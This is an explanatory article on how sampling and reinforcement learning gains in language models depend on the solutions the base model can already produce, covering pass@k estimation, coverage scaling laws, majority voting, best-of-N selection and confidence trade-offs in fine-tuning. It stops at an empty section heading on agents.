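# Why better reasoning depends on the solutions a base model can already produce

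## Base models, sampled solutions and what "support" means

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. People use these models to solve problems in mathematics, programming and science, and can improve their results by running a model many times on the same problem and picking out a good answer. Developers can also train the model by rewarding correct answers. Both methods normally need the model they start from, called the base model, to produce a correct solution at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no correct solution to pick out or reward.

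Since 2025, researchers have argued over how far this requirement goes. Part of the argument is over what "the base model could already solve it" means. The phrase has two different meanings, and under one of them it is true of nearly every solution to nearly every problem.

### How a model writes a solution

Language models generate text in tokens, which are chunks about the size of a short word. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws an end marker. One complete attempt is called a sample, or rollout.

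The probability of a whole solution is therefore a product, with each token's probability depending on the tokens before it:

P(solution) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × … × P(end, given all the tokens)

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. If each of 1,000 tokens has probability 0.99, the full text has a probability of about 1 in 23,000. The chance that one sample is correct, p, can be much higher because it is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that end in a correct answer. These include an enormous number of wordings of the same argument, and any other arguments that work.

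It also depends on how one samples. A setting called temperature divides the scores before the softmax, so a low temperature favours the most likely tokens and a high one spreads the probability out. Another common setting, top-p or nucleus sampling, keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up, say, 95% of the probability.

### Where base models come from

Most models go through several stages of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents an unusually open example from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data and intermediate models from every stage. The model first learns to predict the next token on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, which is called pretraining. Mid-training continues on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate example answers. When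 a stronger model wrote those examples, the process is called distillation.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is often the last stage of training. The model samples several solutions to a problem, a verifier scores each one, and training then makes the high-scoring solutions more likely. A verifier is any procedure that checks whether an answer is correct, such as comparing it with a known answer, running tests on a program, or using a proof checker.

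Some developers skip the stage in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. It drew 16 samples per question and rewarded correct final answers and the use of a required format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

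A "base model" is the model a study starts from and tries to improve, so it differs between studies. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from pretrained models in its mathematics experiments and from fine-tuned models in its programming experiments. The main comparison in *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a small model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Going "beyond the base model" therefore means something different in each case.

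### Strict support and effective support

In probability theory, the support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with non-zero probability. In this strict sense, a language model's support includes every finite string of tokens that the generation rules permit. Softmax gives each of these tokens a positive probability, because e raised to any finite power is positive, and the probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

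*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can give non-zero probability to token sequences that never appear in its training data. The software that splits text into tokens always splits a given text the same way, even though a two-word greeting has hundreds of other possible splits. The model is never trained on those other splits, but they still have non-zero probability under it.

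Being in a model's strict support is therefore a very weak condition. The strict support of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, includes a correct proof of every theorem that has a proof short enough to fit in its context window. The same is true of a program that draws tokens uniformly at random. As Yue and colleagues concede, such a program would also produce a correct solution given an astronomically large number of attempts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular 1,000-token solution is 1 in 10^5000 per attempt.

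The word is "almost" because some ways of turning scores into probabilities do assign exact zeros, as *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) explains. Top-p sampling is a familiar example. Yue and colleagues sampled with top-p at 0.95, so many strings were impossible in their experiments. But anyone can switch that setting off, and the zeros are weak evidence of what the model has learned.

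The useful notion of support is what Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, calls effective support, which requires successful attempts to occur often enough to turn up within a feasible budget of samples. Wu and colleagues make this precise by counting a problem as accessible if the success probability p exceeds a small threshold ε under the stated sampling settings. On either definition, support depends on the model, the problem, the sampling method and the budget. The budget is a real constraint; *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) found that in the reinforcement learning of the Olmo 3 models, generating samples took more time and energy than updating the model.

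If support means strict support, no experiment could disprove the claim that training only brings out solutions the base model already had. Suppose training raises a solution's probability from one in a trillion to one in two. The solution was already in the strict support, so the result is consistent with the claim, even though the model was useless on that problem before training. With effective support, the claim can be tested. An experiment can set a budget of, say, 10,000 samples, find problems on which the base model fails every time, and check whether the trained model solves them.

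### Measuring support with pass@k

The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent samples is correct. One sample fails with probability 1 − p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. The other values depend heavily on how small p is:

| Chance p that one sample is correct | pass@1 | pass@256 | pass@10,000 |
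|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 22.6% | over 99.99% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001% | 0.026% | 1.0% |

An ordinary accuracy test doesn't distinguish between the problems in the lower two rows, because the model fails both. With 10,000 samples, the model will almost certainly solve the problem in the second-to-last row at least once, but almost certainly not the one in the bottom row. If each sample has probability p of being correct, it takes about 3/p samples to have a 95% chance of at least one success, which is three million for the bottom row.

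Training usually draws far fewer samples per problem than a test does. With the 16 samples per question that DeepSeek drew, a problem with p = 0.001 has a 1.6% chance of yielding at least one correct solution to reward. The same problem can therefore be within the model's effective support when an evaluator draws many samples, but outside it during training.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from a finite set of samples. Drawing k samples and noting whether any succeeded gives a very noisy answer. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the estimator that most later work uses. Draw n samples, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

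1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one.

If one of five samples is correct and k is 2, there are C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs, and C(4, 2) = 6 of them consist of two wrong answers. The estimate of pass@2 is therefore 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. Chen and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased, meaning that it averages exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k over repeated experiments. Substituting the observed success rate of 1/5 for p in that formula gives 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. This shortcut is too low on average because it allows the same wrong sample to be drawn twice.

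Averaging pass@k over a set of problems gives coverage, the share of the set that k samples per problem can be expected to solve. Coverage can't be calculated from average accuracy, because at large k it depends mostly on the hardest problems in the set. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems that a single sample from their model Codex solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The average is 0.36, and a problem with that probability would be solved within ten samples about 99% of the time. But coverage of the three problems at ten samples is only 63%, because ten samples still rarely solve the hardest one.

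Sampling settings also affect the result. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their smaller models was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since more varied attempts help when only one has to succeed.

### What zero successes can show

If none of the n samples is correct, the estimator returns zero for every k, but p may still be above zero. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, which stays at or above 5% until p exceeds 1 − 0.05^(1/n), a value just under 3/n. So zero successes in n samples show only that p is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

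Yue and colleagues drew 1,024 samples per problem on AIME 2024. If none of a problem's samples were correct, p could still be nearly 0.3%, and at that rate 10,000 samples would contain about 29 correct solutions. For several other benchmarks they drew 128 samples, which puts the upper bound on p at 2.3%, or about one success in 43 attempts. Wu and colleagues drew up to 8,192 samples on some benchmarks, which lowers the bound to 0.037%. The bound shrinks in proportion to the number of samples but never reaches zero, so "the base model cannot solve this" always means that it did not solve the problem within the samples drawn.

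Large sampling budgets can also cause the opposite error, in which lucky guesses are counted as reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right answer to a given problem 64% of the time. A model's guesses may not be uniform, but a verifier that checks only the final number will still accept some lucky ones. To check for this, Yue and colleagues filtered out the easily guessed problems and read their base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. Of the six problems they could judge, five had at least one solution with sound reasoning, which is reassuring, though the sample is very small. Lucky guesses are less of a concern in programming tasks, because a guessed program rarely passes a full set of tests.

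### A weak claim and a strong one

The dependence on the base model comes in two strengths, and discussions often slide from one to the other.

Under the weak form, a success must turn up among the samples before outcome rewards (rewards for the final answer alone) can teach the model how to succeed. This follows almost directly from arithmetic, because if every attempt scores zero, the scores give no reason to prefer one attempt to another. The weak form does not require a success on every problem, or on the particular problems an evaluator checks.

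An experiment by Qu shows how easy this is to misjudge. Qu trained three small models on artificial string-editing puzzles, and none of them solved any of 150 test problems in 64 samples each. After identical reinforcement learning, two of the models still solved nothing, while the third, a version of Google's Gemma, reached an average accuracy of 48% over three runs. Qu found the reason in the training logs. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 samples. The weak form held, but the test problems had not revealed these early successes.

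The strong form of the claim is that training on rewards can never take a model beyond what its base model could do. Its best-known source is the paper by Yue and colleagues, who conclude that the abilities of models trained with RLVR "originate from and are bounded by the base model". They were writing about current methods and left open whether larger-scale training or better exploration could break the bound, so "never" overstates their conclusion. Whether the bound holds even for current methods is disputed.

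The strong form does not follow from the weak one. Suppose p starts at one in a million for a hard problem and one in a hundred for some easier, related problems. Training can reward correct solutions to the easier problems from the start. If what the model learns from them raises p for the hard problem to one in a thousand, training starts to reward correct solutions to that problem too, and the model may end up solving it reliably. Every reward would have gone to a solution the model sampled, as the weak form requires, but the model would have moved well outside its initial effective support. Experiments are needed to show how often real training runs work this way.

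## Sampling more and choosing an answer

The simplest way to get more out of a base model without changing it is to run it many times on the same problem and return one of the answers. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, often keeps rising over thousands of samples. Picking out the correct answer is harder on many tasks, and some selection methods get worse as the number of samples grows.

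### How far coverage rises

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made the case for large-scale sampling in *Large Language Monkeys*. Their best-known result is on SWE-bench Lite, where a model must fix real GitHub issues by editing a code repository so that its tests pass. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system of the time solved 43% with one attempt each. Sampling could also be cheaper than switching to a better model. The DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues with five attempts each, for $10.80 in total, while GPT-4o solved 24% with one attempt each, for $39.

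Some very weak models gained even more. With 10,000 samples, Pythia-160M, which has only 160 million parameters, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Some of that gain may come from lucky guesses, because the check compares only final answers. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions and found the reasoning sound in over 90% of them, but those came from a much larger model working on grade-school problems. On competitive programming problems, where guessing rarely helps, none of the eight Pythia models solved a single problem with 10,000 samples per problem.

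Newer models show similar gains. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) reports 16 attempts at each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which, like SWE-bench Lite, is a subset of SWE-bench. Qwen3-32B solved 22.6% of the problems in an average attempt, and it solved 51.4% of them at least once in 16 attempts. For Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a model specialised in programming, the figures were 39.6% and 65.6%. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 game-development tasks on the first attempt, 17 within two attempts and 18 within three. It solved ten of those 18 every time, so extra attempts could help only on the other eight, which it solved unreliably.

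Coverage doesn't always keep rising with more runs. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 very hard mathematics problems. Coverage was 29% with one run, then 35%, 39%, 43%, 45% and 46% with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 runs. Epoch AI then ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems that no run had solved, and all 1,000 attempts failed. This put the average success rate on those ten problems below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 would level off below 50% however many times it was run. That limit applied to GPT-5, and a better model got past it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the others, which is about half of the 290.

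### Why a benchmark improves so much more slowly than a problem

On a single problem, all k samples fail with probability (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one sample is correct. Every extra sample multiplies this failure rate by the same factor, so it falls exponentially. Coverage of a whole benchmark behaves differently. Brown and colleagues found that most of their curves roughly followed

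−log(coverage) ≈ a × k^(−b)

with constants a and b that depend on the model and the benchmark. This is a power law. When coverage is near 100%, the left-hand side is almost the same as the share of problems still unsolved, and halving it takes a constant multiple of the samples already drawn.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, asked how exponential curves could average to a power law. They tested Pythia models on 128 MATH problems and confirmed that the failure rate fell exponentially on each problem, while the average over the problems followed a power law.

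Their explanation is that p varies enormously between problems. A few samples are enough to solve the easy ones. After k samples, the problems still unsolved are mostly those with p below about 1/k, so further progress depends on how many of these the benchmark contains. If it has enough of them (a heavy tail), the average improves slowly even though each problem follows its own exponential curve.

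The theorem makes "enough" precise. Let f(p) be the density of success rates, so that the area under f between two values of p is the share of problems in that range. If f(p) is close to C × p^(b−1) when p is near zero, for positive constants C and b, then for large k

−log(coverage) ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which only contributes a constant here. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: a power law with exponent b at large k requires a density of this form near zero.

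*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation. The unsolved share is the average of (1 − p)^k over all problems, or ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp. For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk), which is negligible unless p is around 1/k or smaller. Only the density near zero matters, so C × p^(b−1) can replace f(p). Substituting p = z/k then shows that the unsolved share is approximately k^(−b) × C × ∫ e^(−z) z^(b−1) dz, or C × Γ(b) × k^(−b).

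For example, a benchmark with b = ½ and f(p) = ½ × p^(−½) between 0 and 1 has an average success rate of one in three, but 10% of its problems have p below 0.01 and 1% have p below 0.0001. Since Γ(½) is about 1.77, the theorem gives an unsolved share of about 0.89/√k. The table compares this benchmark with a single problem whose success rate is one in three.

| Samples | Chance of failing one problem with p = 1/3 | Share of the benchmark unsolved |
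|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 27% |
| 100 | about 2 in 10^18 | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.9% |

Halving the unsolved share takes four times as many samples in this example. With b = ¼ it would take 16 times as many.

Not every benchmark has such a tail. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves that coverage improves faster than any power law if very hard problems are rare enough. If instead a benchmark has a group of problems whose p is too low to solve them with any feasible number of samples, coverage levels off, which would fit GPT-5's curve on FrontierMath. The theorem also assumes an infinitely large benchmark. Any real benchmark has a hardest problem, and once k is far above 1/p for that problem, the unsolved share falls exponentially.

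These complications make it risky to extend a coverage curve beyond the data. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual method of fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes, partly because a curve may follow one power law early on and another later. They instead estimate the distribution of p from the number of successes on each problem, and allocate more of their samples to the hardest problems. Their forecasts were much closer than those of earlier methods to the results from 10,000 real samples per problem.

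Such a forecast still depends on an assumption about how many problems have very low success rates. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n samples per problem generally can't determine pass@k for k above n, even with an unlimited number of problems. For example, a problem with a success rate of 0.0001 per sample and one with a rate of 0.0000001 would both almost certainly have no correct answers after ten samples, but 100,000 samples would almost certainly solve the first and probably not the second.

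The base model affects both where coverage starts and how fast it rises with more samples. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found a steeper power law for models trained with more compute, so each doubling of the samples helped those models more.

### Turning coverage into accuracy

With a perfect verifier, accuracy equals coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. The system draws samples until the verifier accepts one, then returns it. This takes 1/p samples on average, where p is the probability that a sample is correct. The correct answer doesn't have to be more common than the wrong ones. A proof checker for a formal language such as Lean is close to a perfect verifier.

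Without a reliable verifier, most of the gain can disappear. Brown and colleagues sampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH and chose answers by majority vote, by a reward model (a model trained to score the quality of answers) and by a combination of the two. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports a similar gap on hard geometry problems. Going from 8 to 16 samples raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9%, while the accuracy of answers chosen with a learned verifier stayed at about 38%.

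Better selection can recover some of the loss. In *SWE-World* (2026), a programming agent solved 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt. Choosing among eight attempts with two older learned verifiers raised this to about 59.5%, and a new verifier that predicts test outcomes raised it to 68.2%. The gains are often smaller. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) used learned verifiers to choose among 32 attempts on the same benchmark, and gained 4.5 percentage points for its largest model and up to 7.9 for smaller ones. These results were still well below coverage.

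### Majority voting

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns the most common answer among the samples, even if that answer gets less than half of the votes. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that as the number of samples grows, the winner becomes the model's most likely answer. The accuracy of the vote therefore tends to 100% if that answer is correct and to zero if it is wrong, even as coverage of the same problem tends to 100%.

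Suppose a model gives the correct answer in 20% of its samples, one particular wrong answer in 35%, and nine other wrong answers in 5% each.

| Samples | Chance that at least one is correct | Chance that the vote is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 25 | 99.6% | about 15% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | about 2% |
| 400 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

Suppose a model gives the correct answer in about 20 of 100 samples but gives one particular wrong answer much more often. Choosing the most common answer will then almost always select the wrong one, and drawing more samples makes this error more likely.

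The speed depends on the favourite's margin over the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that with K votes, m possible answers and a margin of γ, the favourite wins with probability at least

1 − (m − 1) × e^(−Kγ²/2)

In the example, γ is 0.15 and m is 11, so the favourite is guaranteed to win at least 89% of the time with 400 votes. The table shows that it wins far more often, so the bound is loose. Because the exponent contains γ², a margin one third as large requires nine times as many votes for the same guarantee. If the correct answer had 36% and its rival 35%, the vote would eventually pick the correct answer, but it would take roughly 19,000 samples to do so with 95% probability.

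A correct answer that appears in 20% of samples can also win the vote easily if the wrong samples scatter, for example if no wrong answer appears in more than 10%. Bay and Yearick show how much this matters using 500 MATH problems that a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, attempted 256 times each. Coverage reached 88%, while voting accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. On the others that voting got right, the correct answer won only because the wrong samples were split among different answers.

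Voting can raise average accuracy while making a correct answer less likely on many individual questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared a single sample with a vote over 64 samples on 198 graduate-level science questions. With voting, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9%, but its chance of answering correctly fell on 56.6% of the questions. Llama-3-8B's average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, but its chance fell on 65.7% of the questions. The averages rose because a few large gains outweighed many smaller losses. Voting may hurt on a smaller share of questions in other settings, since these models are small and multiple-choice questions give wrong samples few options to spread across.

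Trusting the vote only when most of the samples agree didn't help in Bahuguna's data. Even on the questions with the strongest agreement, Qwen's most common answer was correct just 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%.

### Picking the answer with the highest score

Best-of-N sampling draws N samples, scores each one with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. A correct answer doesn't have to be common, as long as it outscores the wrong ones. But taking the highest score also favors samples that the reward model overrates, and a larger pool contains more of the rare samples that it overrates badly.

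Suppose 20% of samples are correct, and 0.1% are wrong but get a higher reward model score than any correct sample. The other wrong samples all score below the correct ones. Best-of-N then succeeds when the N samples include at least one correct answer and none of the high-scoring wrong ones, which has probability 0.999^N − 0.799^N.

| N | Accuracy of best-of-N |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 88% |
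| 24 | 97% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | under 1% |

A reward model that is wrong about one sample in 1,000 works very well for choosing among 24 samples, but with 5,000 samples the highest-scoring answer is almost always one that the model scored too highly.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version of this. They measure how far the true quality of the chosen answer falls short of what some better strategy would achieve. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall of best-of-N is at most about

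𝒞/N + √N × ε

Here ε is the typical error of the reward model on the base model's samples, and 𝒞 is the coverage coefficient, which measures how rarely the base model produces what the better strategy would. If the better strategy returns only correct samples, in the proportions the base model produces them, 𝒞 is 1/p. As N grows, the 𝒞/N part falls because a good answer is more likely to be among the samples, but the √N × ε part rises because the highest score is more likely to be a mistake.

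Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall grows in proportion to √N × ε, because an upper bound alone wouldn't show that best-of-N gets worse as N increases. In their experiments on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with N and then fell. The best N depends on the problem and on errors in the reward model that nobody has measured, so it is hard to know when to stop sampling.

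Huang and colleagues' alternative method accepts samples at random, with a probability that rises with the score, instead of always taking the top-scoring one. This limits how many times more likely any answer can become than it was under the base model. If the limit were 20 in the example above, the method would return the misleading answers at most 2% of the time, however many samples it drew. Huang and colleagues prove that the method's guaranteed quality doesn't fall as N grows, although its actual quality can fall to the guaranteed level. The limit also applies to correct answers, which is a drawback on hard problems. With the same limit, a correct answer that the base model gives once in 1,000 samples could also be returned at most 2% of the time.

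### Tests that accept wrong answers

For programs, the usual verifier is a set of tests, which accepts or rejects each sample instead of ranking the samples. Suppose 1% of samples are correct and pass, 2% are wrong but pass anyway, and the rest fail. The first sample to pass then has a one-in-three chance of being correct. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one passes, but the first to pass still has the same chance of being correct.

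Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on two programming benchmarks. They accepted any program that passed the original tests, then checked it with a much larger set. Weaker models' programs were more likely to pass the original tests despite being wrong. For several models, accuracy with unlimited samples would still be below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single sample. Sampling can therefore help a weak model match a strong one on the original tests even though its programs are more often wrong.

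Over a whole benchmark, the share of accepted programs that are wrong also tends to rise with the number of attempts. Easy problems get correct solutions early, so the programs accepted later are mostly for hard problems, where wrong ones are more common. If wrong programs do no harm, this rise is no reason to stop sampling. But when Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared in detail.

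Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues ran known correct solutions to 122 competitive programming problems, and for 35 of the problems the tests rejected some of these solutions. This is usually less serious, since another correct sample may pass. They also found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results, so an attempt could pass by luck. Their results changed little when they removed those problems.

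### Which methods need the correct answer to lead

If a base model answers a problem correctly in 1% of its samples, 300 samples give a 95% chance of at least one correct answer, which a perfect verifier will identify. Imperfect tests can also be enough, but only if wrong samples pass them much less than 1% of the time. Best-of-N works only if wrong answers that outscore the correct ones are so rare that a few hundred samples probably contain none.

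Majority voting requires much more from the base model. If the model gives the correct answer 1% of the time, that answer wins only if every wrong answer appears less than 1% of the time, so the errors must be spread over at least 100 different answers. That can happen when the answer is a large number and the model is mostly guessing. Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* describes a problem whose answer is a large integer, which a model got right in one of 11 attempts. A proof checker or an answer key would identify that one success. In a vote, the correct answer could at best tie for first place, and it would lose if any two of the ten wrong attempts agreed.

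## How overconfidence removes correct answers on hard problems

Every method of choosing among samples needs at least one correct sample. Training can make this less likely on hard problems even while it raises average accuracy, because a model that becomes more confident in its most likely answer gives other answers less often. If that answer is wrong, the correct one may no longer appear in any practical number of samples.

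### Confidence and calibration

A model's confidence in an answer is the probability that one sample gives that answer. Researchers often estimate it by drawing many samples and counting how many give that answer. Some of the methods reviewed in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) first group answers by meaning, so that "12" and "twelve" count as one answer.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. If fewer are correct, the model is overconfident. The two small models Bahuguna tested were overconfident, since they were often wrong even on the questions where their samples agreed most. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that writing out the reasoning before answering can make calibration worse, and it cites studies in which some forms of post-training did too.

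A model that gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time can give the right one at most 10% of the time, so a 95% chance of getting the right answer at least once takes at least 29 samples. If the model gives the wrong answer 99.9% of the time, it takes at least about 3,000.

*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the harm from overconfidence with a test of two problems. One model puts all its probability on one answer to each problem, and is right on the first and wrong on the second. The other model answers each problem correctly 10% of the time.

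| Samples per problem | Coverage of the certain model | Coverage of the uncertain model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 7 | 50% | 52% |
| 20 | 50% | 88% |
| 50 | 50% | 99.5% |

The certain model is five times as accurate with one sample, but more samples never help it.

### Fine-tuning that raises accuracy and lowers coverage

Chen, Raventós and colleagues found the same trade-off in a real model. They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3-8B on 12,000 MATH problems to state the answer without reasoning first. The loss was the standard cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. After each epoch, or pass through the training data, they tested the model on 500 other problems.

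| Epoch | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Accuracy rose with every epoch while coverage at 256 and 4,000 samples fell. In the larger Llama-3-70B, pass@1 also rose, from 5.9% to 7.9%, while pass@4,000 fell from 84.2% to 65.9%.

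This can happen only across a set of problems, if p rises a lot on some and falls on others, because raising p on a single problem raises its pass@k for every k. To check whether overconfidence was responsible, Chen, Raventós and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to the answer it produces by always picking the most likely next token. On the test problems, this probability rose during training, and by the end only a small share of the highly confident answers were correct.

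Some of the lost coverage probably came from lucky guesses. On AIME 2024, pass@4,000 fell from 80.5% to 35.8% over the same four epochs, but 4,000 random guesses would include the right answer to an AIME problem 98% of the time. The AIME result therefore reflects the variety of the model's guesses more than its mathematical ability. The MATH figures may have the same weakness to a lesser degree, since the model gave no reasoning there either.

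The effect was much milder when the model learned to write out its reasoning. Pass@64 rose from 51.2% after one epoch to 61.7% after three, then fell to 60.9% after five, a drop not much larger than the measurement error. These experiments date from early 2025, and the Llama 3 models are far weaker than current ones. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) notes that Cobbe and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2021 when they fine-tuned models on grade-school mathematics. Pass@k started to fall early in training while pass@1 kept improving.

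### How confident a model should be

The best level of confidence depends on how many samples a user will draw. Rank a model's answers to each problem from most to least likely. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the model's confidence in them, and r₁, r₂ and so on the share of problems on which each rank holds the correct answer. If the model has the same confidences on every problem, k samples miss the answer at rank i with probability (1 − qᵢ)^k, and so

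coverage = 1 − Σ rᵢ × (1 − qᵢ)^k

Suppose the top answer is correct on 70% of problems and the second on the other 30%. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best confidence in the top answer for two or more samples:

q₁ = 1 / (1 + (3/7)^(1/(k−1)))

The confidence that maximizes coverage is 70% for two samples, 52% for ten and 50.2% for 100. With only one sample, the model should give its top answer every time. A calibrated model would be 70% confident here, which is best only for exactly two samples. With more samples, coverage is highest when the model is less confident than its accuracy justifies.

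Chen, Raventós and colleagues prove bounds for the general case, assuming that higher-ranked answers are at least as likely to be correct. If the top m answers include the correct one on at least a share 1 − ε of the problems, the best top confidence for k samples satisfies

q₁ ≤ 1 − a(m − 1)/(m − 1 + a), where a = [(1 − r₁ − ε) / ((m − 1) × r₁)]^(1/(k−1))

For example, suppose the top answer is correct 40% of the time and the top ten answers include the correct one 90% of the time. The best confidence in the top answer is at most 86% for two samples, 26% for ten and 12% for 100, and this upper bound approaches 10% as the number of samples, k, grows. A matching lower bound approaches 100% as k falls towards one, so a model that will answer only once should be very confident in its top answer.

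Standard training doesn't take the number of samples into account. It keeps raising the probability of correct training answers that are already likely, most often on easy problems. Chen, Raventós and colleagues calculated how one more training step on unseen problems of each difficulty would change a test loss based on pass@256. Early in the first epoch, training on problems of any difficulty lowered the loss. Near the end of the epoch, problems at the second-easiest level no longer helped, and the easiest ones raised the loss.

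### Training for coverage directly

Chen, Raventós and colleagues replaced the standard loss with one that matches the sampling budget. For a budget of K samples, it is

loss = −log(1 − (1 − p)^K)

This is the negative logarithm of pass@K on the training problem. With K = 1 it reduces to the standard loss. In general, its gradient is the standard gradient multiplied by

F = K × p × (1 − p)^(K−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^K)

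For K = 256, F is 0.99 when p is 0.0001, 0.58 when p is 1/256, 0.21 when p is 0.01 and about 0.00003 when p is 0.05. Training therefore strongly reinforces a correct answer when it is rare and almost stops reinforcing it once 256 samples are nearly certain to include it.

When the model answered MATH problems directly, this loss gave higher coverage than the standard loss if the test allowed many samples. It worked best when K was close to the number of samples in the test, so no single K was best for every number of samples. When the model wrote out its reasoning, Chen, Raventós and colleagues had to estimate p from 64 samples per training problem, which took roughly ten times as much computation as the training update. After five epochs with K = 64, pass@64 was 64.3%, compared with 60.9% for the standard loss, but pass@1 was lower, at 7.8% compared with 9.9%.

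The theorem-proving results avoid the guessing problem because a proof checker tests every step. A small model trained with the standard loss proved 37.4% of the problems in MiniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, with 4,000 attempts per problem. Applying the new loss to whole proofs raised this to 38.7%, and applying it to individual steps raised it to 39.5% at the best setting. Five models trained with different limits on their confidence together proved 43.6%, compared with 39.5% for the standard model with the same total number of attempts. Most of that gain came from combining models that searched in different ways.

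### What post-training does to agents

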